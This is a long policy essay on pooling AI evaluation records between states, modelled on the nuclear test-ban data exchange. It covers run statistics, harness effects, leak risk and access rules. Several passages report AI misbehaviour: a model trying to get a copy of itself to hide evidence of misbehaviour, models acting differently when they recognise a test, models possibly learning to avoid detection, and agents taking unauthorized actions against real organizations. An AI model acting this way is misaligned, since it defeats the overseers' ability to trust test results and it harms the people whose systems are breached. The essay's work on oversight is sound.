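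ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other to see what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A state that wants to know whether a model is dangerous should usually prefer the second kind of test, because an attacker would use the best tools available. If a company relied on something like the standard harness to claim that a model was weak, the pool's record of the harness would give the state a good reason to doubt the claim. But the state could not work out the higher score from the pool's records, just as nobody could have worked out 98.6 percent from the transcripts of the runs that scored 62.7 percent.

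The better harness also produces a less complete record. ARC Prize says it cannot see the reasoning the harness preserves, so only OpenAI could add that reasoning to a shared pool of records.

Even the second harness may understate what the model can do. In a third setup, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and the model built tools for each game, including map readers and planners. A state that asks for new runs should therefore specify which tools the model can use as carefully as it specifies the tasks.

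### A null result with nine successes

Some risk claims concern what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models.

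The main question was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A company could accurately report that AI made no significant difference, and might then claim that its models do not help novices make dangerous viruses. A state that had only the summary could easily accept that claim.

The counts give that claim little support, because only nine people finished across both groups. If two more of those with AI had finished, the success rates would have been 7.8 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without it, and AI would have appeared to help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI making it more than two and a half times as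 high.

Hong and colleagues say that the trial was too small. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. At the rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times this trial's total.

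After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86 percent probability of any benefit. The main result concerns finishing all three core tasks, so the 1.42 figure doesn't measure the increase in the number of novices who could complete the whole process.

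An analyst with the records could test how several other choices affect the result. The most important is probably whom to include. In growing and maintaining human cells, 69 percent of all participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, and the difference just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, and the difference was significant. The comparison of all participants is safer to rely on, since AI might have influenced who kept attending. The trial also tested several tasks without correcting for the greater chance that at least one difference would appear significant by luck.

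The researchers also chose to relax their definition of success, cutting the amount of virus that participants had to produce to a fifth of the original target because the supplies they had handed out were too small. They made the change after the laboratory work ended but before they learned who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new target to favour either group. A state that had each participant's measurements could apply the original target and check whether all nine successes still met it. The researchers have published their analysis code, so other analysts could follow the calculation once they had the measurements.

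The intermediate steps may be more informative than the successes. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and participants with AI were ahead at 21 of them. This makes a modest benefit more plausible than the 4 and 5 successes suggest. I would not claim more than a modest benefit, because the same people appear at every step and the steps depend on each other.

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so the result is already old evidence about what today's models can do.

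### How many clean runs it takes

Many safety claims are reports that something bad never happened. A company might say that its model never tried to disable its monitoring in 100 test runs. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, a simple rule used by medical researchers puts the upper end of the 95 percent interval for its true rate at about 3/*n*, which is 3 percent for 100 runs.

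The rule is based on the event rates that would make a clean record unlikely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for a small *p* gives about 3/*n*. For example, if the true rate is 3 percent, the chance of 100 clean runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
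| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A model that misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and carries out a million tasks a day, would misbehave about 100 times a day. A test of 100 runs would miss the problem 99 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 30,000 runs with no failures, or about 47,000 runs if one fails.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. With transcripts, a state could check how thoroughly a company looked for bad behaviour in an AI test. If the state's analysts reread a sample of the transcripts and found that the company's software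 had missed half of the bad behaviour, the limit for 100 apparently clean runs would double to 6 percent.

A pool would be especially useful here because it could combine evidence. Ten evaluators with 3,000 clean runs each could together rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which none of them could do alone. But they would have to test the same version of the model under comparable conditions, and the runs would have to be reasonably independent. Repeating 100 tasks 300 times each produces 30,000 runs, but provides little evidence about a failure that only a different task would trigger.

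### What it costs to run a test again

Re-reading records is cheap compared with making new ones. A recent guide to the price of new runs is *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a set of long professional tasks published for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* gives average costs per task of about $16 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, $51 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $54 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 100 runs would cost between $1,600 and $5,400, which most governments could afford. The 30,000 runs needed to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost between about $490,000 and $1.6 million, though shorter tasks would cost less.

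Somebody also has to check the results. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 transcripts, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A state would probably have software sort the transcripts and have people read a sample, but the software would introduce its own mistakes.

ARC Prize's tests of twelve combinations of harness and reasoning effort cost about $360,000 in total, roughly 250 times what Tonga pays the CTBTO in a year. Trials with people are even harder to repeat. The biology trial would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session, and it also needed a laboratory and staff.

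A state that pays for new runs may get a different result even if the original evaluators made no mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize later tested the same two features with Astra, a newer model, and also found much higher scores at all six levels of effort. A different organization therefore reproduced the effect of the harness, but the scores themselves depended on the settings.

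Rankings can also depend on which fields are included. Opus 5.5 came first on GDPx with 12 percent, and Astra came third with 9.6 percent. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered both scores. When it left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields in which the filters intervened, Astra came first. A state with scores for each field could make this correction without new runs, but it would need transcripts to distinguish a blocked answer from a wrong one.

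These comparisons all involve a change in the settings or the selection of tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much a score varies when an evaluator repeats exactly the same test. A state should ask for several runs of each task before it gives much weight to a small difference in scores.

### What the records cannot settle

Good records show how hard the evaluators tried, but not how much better the model would have done if they had tried harder. OpenAI knows its own models as well as anyone, but GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores still puzzled it before it changed the two settings. Outside evaluators often have less time and knowledge. When METR (2026) checked Claude Opus 5.5 before release, it had ten business days of access and used five tasks.

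The biology trial had the same problem with its participants. They received four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. Better-trained users might have got more help, although participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

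Selective supply is a more serious limit because it can mislead an analyst who makes no mistakes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company examining that claim. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

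Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, mentions three that finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. A state whose pool held only records of released models could reach that conclusion even if its analysis was sound.

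Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This does not prove that the company was wrong in August, since METR's estimate is for October. Readers can check only so much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other analysts might therefore have read it differently, which is a good reason to let more of them see it.

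Companies also differ in what they release. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's time horizons suggest. He says he could use little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not released data of comparable detail and quality. A state that wanted to know whether the same gap exists at Anthropic would have to ask the company.

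Evaluation awareness can make even a complete set of records misleading. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, even 30,000 clean test runs don't give an upper bound on how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

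When transcripts include the model's reasoning, an analyst can search them for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Finding none is weak evidence that it had no such suspicion, since a model may not write down everything that influences it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a store of test records would not provide.

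### The case for limited records

Supporters of a pool could reply, largely correctly, that a state doesn't need complete records to notice that a claim goes further than its evidence. Anyone can see that the nine successes in the biology trial are too few to show that AI gives novices no help. A company that reports 100 clean runs has not shown that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000, whatever the transcripts contain.

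When GPT-6 Astra launched, its score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent, still about eight times Sol's. TNW had published the misleading comparison itself and could correct it without a transcript because ARC Prize had published the settings.

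Checks like these are better at challenging a claim than confirming it. An analyst can show that the evidence does not support a company's conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Similarly, NORSAR could dispute the certainty of the American accusation over Lop Nor but could not clear China. A small state would often be unable to go further than this, and its government might find "unproven" an awkward answer when deciding whether to allow a product.

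A company could also learn which records cause it trouble and stop supplying them. States can discourage this by treating a claim without records as unsupported, so that a company gains nothing by withholding them. They would also have to be fair to companies that share a lot. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents and gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and much of the embarrassing evidence about the model became public as a result. If states punished such openness more severely than silence, other companies would have good reason to share less.

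## Access rules, secrecy and the terms leading powers might accept

On 3 December 2026, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Every government relies on encryption to protect payments and official messages, so other countries have good reason to check the assessment. Their experts would need the details of the discoveries to do this, but if the assessment is wrong, those details could help someone break the encryption.

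A company may therefore have a better reason for withholding test records than avoiding embarrassment. Access rules for a pool of AI assessment data would need to allow for such reasons without letting suppliers use them as an excuse, and the leading AI powers would have to accept those rules.

### What a leak could give away

Some of the records are trade secrets. Notes on elicitation show how a company gets the best performance from its model, and a rival could use transcripts that include the model's reasoning to train its own. Other records expose security weaknesses, and a transcript of a successful break-in is close to a set of instructions for repeating it. In biology, a transcript could contain details that help someone make a weapon.

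Test-ban data reveal much less. Seismic recordings register mine blasts and can show that something exploded at a military range, as at Nyonoksa in 2019, but they do not show how a weapon works. Even for North Korea's largest test, analysts could only estimate a range of yields. The host country often could not have kept the event secret anyway, because stations abroad record the same waves.

AI transcripts are more like on-site inspections, because they come from inside the facility. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a complete test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

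Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, also warns that data that looks harmless can reveal more when combined. Regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a recipient could keep the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI. He is writing about monitoring model training, but test records could also reveal more than intended. A rival might infer from a sudden increase in test runs that a company is about to release a model.

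The harm from a leak also lasts longer for some records than for others. The durations below are rough judgements.

| Record | What a leak could give away | How long it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and settings | Where a model is weak | Until the next model |
| Test questions | Material for training models to pass the test | Until evaluators write new questions |
| Harness and elicitation notes | Engineering methods | Until rivals catch up |
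| Hacking transcripts | Working attacks | Until owners fix the flaws |
| Biology transcripts | Steps towards a weapon | Possibly decades |

### How membership affects the risk

Suppose every member of the pool holds a full copy of the records, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. If *p* is each member's chance and *n* is the number of members, then:

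chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 10 members, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent a year. With 180 members, it is about 84 percent.

| Each member's yearly chance | 10 members, one year | 180 members, one year | 10 members, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 84% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The 1 percent is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. With 180 members, the combined risk would stay at 10 percent a year only if each member's annual chance of a leak were about 0.06 percent, or one leak in 1,700 years.

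The chance of a leak also depends on whether members leak independently. If every member used the same software, one flaw in it could expose all the copies at once. In the extreme case where members only ever leak together, the yearly chance of a leak is 1 percent however many members there are.

Some members would also be less careful than others. If 170 of them each had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking and the other ten each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak would be 71 percent. Without those ten, it would be 16 percent. The ten could include great powers, because a great power with thousands of authorized users has more people who could leak and is a more attractive target for spies.

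Limiting the pool to ten members would mostly delay a leak. If each member had a 1 percent chance of leaking each year, a leak within seven years would be more likely than not. The delay is useful for hacking transcripts, which lose much of their danger once somebody fixes the flaws, but it helps much less with biology.

Designers can most easily change the assumption that every member holds a copy. If the records stay in one place and analysts come to them, adding a member adds a reader but no new copy to protect. The central store then becomes the main target, so its security has to be much better than an average member's.

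### Six ways to give access

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries for everyone | Cheap, with no raw records to leak | Nobody can rescore a run |
| Full records for every state | Closest to the test ban, and lets analysts ask new questions | The highest risk of a leak |
| Tiers by hazard | Keeps most records open and restricts the most dangerous | Somebody has to decide what is dangerous |
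| Supervised reading rooms | Analysts can read transcripts without taking copies | Slow, and may require travel |
| Secure queries | Analysts can get counts and averages from home | They cannot read the transcripts |
| A state's own analysis at the host | Applies the state's own method to the full records | The state needs a programmer |

A reading room is slow but might be fast enough for a small case. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each transcript could read the 88 failures from the hacking example in two or three days, but could read only a sample of 30,000 clean runs.

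METR's access to Anthropic gives some idea of what supervised reading can achieve. Its staff saw enough to estimate for themselves how much AI had sped up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Under such an arrangement, a government's analysts might learn enough to advise their ministers but be unable to show other governments the evidence for their conclusion.

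With secure queries, the analyst sends a question and the host returns only the answer. An analyst might ask how many of the 100 hacking tasks the model completed, excluding those where the connection was lost, and be told 12 of 82. But questions that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. If the model completed 12 of all 100 tasks, and 11 of the 99 that remain without task 37, then it must have completed task 37. An attacker could learn this way which kinds of target the model can break into.

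The host can make this harder by limiting the number of questions or adding small random errors to the answers. Such errors would barely affect a count of 30,000 but could make a small one misleading. In the biology trial, four participants with AI and five without it finished all the core tasks. An error of two in either number could change which group appeared to do better.

The last arrangement in the table resembles the treaty's rule that the International Data Centre must run software a state supplies. For the hacking claim, a state could write a program that sorts the 88 failures into refusals, lost connections and real failures. The host would check that the program returned only totals, with no transcripts hidden in the output, then run it on the full records. It would send back a signed result and a fingerprint of the records, so the state could tell if somebody later replaced them.

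The state also needs to know that the host ran its program. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both parties have approved, without giving either party access to the other's sensitive data. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would be a good place for such chips.

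The pool's own staff should approve the code a state uses to check an AI company's claims. If the company had to approve it, the company could see what the state suspected and object to awkward questions. In Vienna, international staff install a state's software.

Evidence on how well such methods work is limited. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it does not show that the method would protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. He calls the general goal "filterability", meaning that a state can confirm compliance without learning secrets recorded in the same data, and the monitored side can check what that state has learned. Filtering is easier when a state wants a number than when its analyst needs to examine how a model behaved.

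A host that also ran new tests would take on another risk, because the tested models could act against outsiders. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions by two models against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. A pool that only stored old transcripts could not cause such incidents, which is a good reason to start with records and add new tests later.

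### Do tiers bring the inequality back?

Sorting records by hazard would restore much of the inequality if only trusted states could see the most important evidence. Applying the same rule to every reader can avoid this. A rule that nobody may copy a biology transcript treats Tonga and the United States alike, unlike a rule that lets only ten states with advanced laboratories read it.

Even a neutral rule can't make access fully equal, because a great power may see its own companies' records outside the pool. Nolan describes a voluntary American framework under which developers can hand a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. A presidential order of June 2026 lets officials classify the process for deciding which models qualify, and the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The framework also gives "trusted partners" early access to the most powerful models.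 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. The secrecy is also a problem for foreign governments that have not seen the rulebook.

The pool would also need to stop suppliers from labelling embarrassing records as dangerous. Its staff could classify the records and publish a general reason for each decision, and restrictions could expire unless staff renewed them. Every state should have some way to check every finding, even if only by sending a program for the host to run. Otherwise a company could put the weakest part of its evidence in the highest tier.

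Practical conditions can exclude states as effectively as formal ones. If the pool required a secure room in each capital, a small government might be unable to afford one. Many signatories had no access to the test ban's monitoring data in 2025, even though the yearly fee was tiny. The pool would need to pay for travel and training, or provide shared regional reading rooms.

A panel of experts could examine the most dangerous records on behalf of all members. Daley suggests a similar panel for a different task, the more sensitive tests of whether a state could evade an AI agreement. His panel would have suitable security clearances or the trust of both sides, and would protect its methods but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. In a pool, such a panel would give small states better evidence than a company's own assurances, especially if they could nominate members. But it would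 lose part of what makes the test ban useful, because states could not repeat the analysis themselves. Letting each state put questions to the panel, and publishing any disagreement among the experts, would reduce the loss.

### What a country at risk is owed

The case for restricting access is very strong when a record contains details useful for making a weapon. Nobody can undo a leak, and its victims may live in countries that had no say in who received the data. A small state also gains little from holding instructions it will never use. Restricting access may also produce more evidence overall if it makes companies willing to submit records they would otherwise withhold.

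Excluded states can reply that they bear the risks anyway. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal. Australia did not build the model, and the developer's assurances could not have prepared it for such an incident. A state also needs to see the evidence to decide sensibly whether to let its hospitals and banks use a system.

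People who bear a risk have a strong claim to the evidence about it. The developer chooses to create the risk and earns the profit, while people elsewhere bear part of the danger without having agreed to it. If the developer also holds all the evidence, those people cannot find out whether they should object.

A small state is not necessarily owed every record a foreign AI company holds. People who live beside a chemical plant should know what could escape and how likely that is, but they do not need the company's recipe. They can usually accept an inspector's report because their own government appointed the inspector. A small state has no such inspector inside a foreign AI company, but it can reasonably demand a check by someone it has chosen, using a method it can question. Its own analyst could read the records in a reading room, or it could run its own program where the records are held,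 without receiving a copy.

Writing for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme AI risks if countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He therefore wants rules and access negotiated together. According to UN figures he cites, 118 countries belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

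Stauffacher uses "access" mainly to mean open models and shared computing power, and he says little about test records. But his warning about the nuclear non-proliferation treaty applies to test records too. Under that treaty, states accepted restrictions in return for a promise of peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise. If small states had to accept AI rules immediately but wait ten years for the assessment data, they would have good reason to expect that the promise of data would not be fully kept either.

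### Why nuclear powers accepted equal data

The nuclear powers gave up little when they agreed to share monitoring data. The treaty let them keep using their own sensors and intelligence without sharing the results. It also left the final judgement to each state, so the staff in Vienna could not rule that a power had broken the treaty. In return, the powers received recordings from stations on each other's territory.

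American support also depended on keeping national intelligence. Equal access therefore gave every state a minimum of information without limiting what the strongest states could know, which made the bargain less fair but easier to accept.

States would give up more by sharing AI risk findings than by sharing test-ban data. No foreign sensor can detect a company's private AI test, so a state with leading AI companies would be giving away evidence that others could not get any other way, and it would want something in exchange.

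Leading powers might gain credibility by depositing their records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that US companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A third country has little way to check how large this danger is, or whether American models are any safer. Deposited records from both sides would make the accusation more convincing if true and easier for China to refute if false. But credibility is a weak incentive for a company whose customers buy its product anyway.

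Receiving data on a rival in exchange for one's own is a stronger incentive, and it probably did the most to hold the test-ban system together. Daley thinks the United States and China might accept limited mutual monitoring if neither expects a small lead to last and both fear being surprised. A country that expects its lead to become decisive and permanent has little reason to warn anyone.

The exchange would also be uneven. Stauffacher notes that China publishes the weights of several of its leading models, so American evaluators can already test those without a pool. The best American models are mostly closed. The United States would therefore give China records that China cannot produce itself, and receive some that American evaluators could largely reproduce. Including unreleased models would make the exchange more balanced, but both governments will want to protect those models most.

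Conditions on market access would put more direct pressure on the companies. A group of countries could refuse to approve or buy a model unless its developer deposited the records behind its safety claims. A company could ignore the market of one small state, but a large group would be harder to ignore, particularly if it included the EU, which can already demand documents. But a ban on sales would not affect a model that a company uses only internally, and the United States might retaliate against countries that imposed the condition.

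### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the idea in Washington later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. The name uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

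The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Knowing the other's testing methods would help each government interpret the other's results, but it would need the records to redo the analysis. Bessent's description does not provide for sharing even the testing methods with other countries.

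When the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their officials had still not settled the details of the alert system, according to Veja. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A small state therefore could not check the exact wording of the promise, let alone whether anyone was keeping it. The next meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

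The two leaders also disagreed about international rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Xi had warned in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China's position is closer to that of the excluded states, but it also serves China's interest in having developing nations use its open models. China could support open models without sharing the records of its own safety tests.

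The chip dispute could affect the design of a pool. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres in other countries that rent out computing power. Analysts can count results in old transcripts without such chips, but they would probably need them to run a leading model again. Chinese analysts might therefore need an exemption to run new tests at a shared facility.

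The alert system is the easiest part to extend to other countries. Washington and Beijing could send every government a short notice of each serious incident and keep the technical details between themselves. That would be far less than a shared pool, but a state would at least know when to search its own networks for damage.

### The White House accord

The companies have made more specific promises than the two governments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord of 29 September as voluntary. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists four layers of control: companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent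 outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

At the meeting on 3 December, the companies set deadlines for those promises. They agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees review compliance by the same date (CNA). The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, although there is no legal penalty if it hasn't.

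The accord gives other governments no right to see the auditors' evidence. The auditors and internal teams report to the board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits based on very different tests, and a foreign government that saw only the results would not know which test was stricter.

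Still, the auditors could supply records to a pool. They will presumably collect many of the records it would need, and a company could let them deposit a copy or run a reading room. Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which could include a common format for test records. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A pool would raise similar concerns if rival companies could read each other's records, so companies should be able to submit records without seeing anyone else's.

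### Who would run the pool and pay for it

The store needs a technical staff that no single supplier controls. The network of AI institutes has the most relevant expertise, but it has only ten members, and China is not one of them. The UN's scientific panel has a broader mandate, and Stauffacher proposes that it review the threshold at which binding rules would apply to a model. Experts who meet periodically could do that review, but protecting transcripts and checking visitors' software is daily work that would require a permanent secretariat like the one in Vienna.

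Member states could approve the access rules by a large majority, with no veto for the countries that supply most of the records, though those countries would probably ask for one. A reasonable compromise would let them delay the release of a particular record while independent experts reviewed the hazard, but not block it indefinitely.

If the pool cost a hypothetical $50 million a year and used the UN scale, the United States would pay about $11 million and Tonga about $500. The test ban has shown the weakness of this method, because its budget suffers when one large contributor pays late. Companies could instead pay a fixed fee for each model they release. Because they would be funding their own scrutiny, a formula should set the fee, and they should have no say in how the secretariat spends it.

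Certifying that the records are complete would be harder than storing them. Scher and Thiergart discuss a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre lists what its chips have done and inspectors check parts of the list. It is designed to catch large training runs, and a test left out of the records would be far too small for it to detect. Suppose a company accounts for 99 percent of 10 million chip-hours. If a series of 100 hacking tests takes 1,000 chip-hours, the unexplained 1 percent could include 100 such series.

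An auditor inside the company could do better by choosing 100 runs at random from the company's internal logs and looking for each of them in the pool. If all 100 were there, the rule used for clean test runs would put the missing share at no more than about 3 percent. This works only for runs that the company logged, so the auditor should also interview staff. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. Somebody must also check the auditors, and new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors may offer a model.

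A company could begin by depositing only cryptographic fingerprints of records too sensitive to hand over. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the contents but would expose any later change to the records. Depositing them would cost almost nothing and would not need a treaty, but it would not make the company produce the records themselves.

States would also have to test these arrangements before relying on them. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades trying out the test ban's data exchange, and argues that AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. One such exercise could use an invented company's records, with a few scoring errors and secrets planted in them. The organizers would then see whether analysts using a reading room or secure queries found the errors, and whether they also found the secrets.

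### When a supplier withholds records

Members of a pool need to agree on the consequences of withholding a record before anyone does it, because any penalty proposed afterwards will look like an attack on a particular company or country. The secretariat could first set a deadline and announce that the record was missing. If the record still didn't arrive, the pool could mark the claim as unsupported, and members could require new tests before they approved the model. Daley suggests graduated penalties for breaking an AI agreement, up to suspending a partner's market access.

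Cutting off a state's access to the pool would be a poor penalty. A great power would lose very little, since it has its own intelligence, and it might stop submitting anything to the pool. The penalty would also punish a government for something a company did, perhaps against that government's wishes.

A company might want to submit its records but be unable to because the government has classified them after a national security review. The pool could not fairly punish the company for obeying the law, but it should not accept the classified finding as proven either. A small state would then have to treat the finding much as it treats the American accusation about Lop Nor, as a statement by a government that may well have better evidence but has not shown it.
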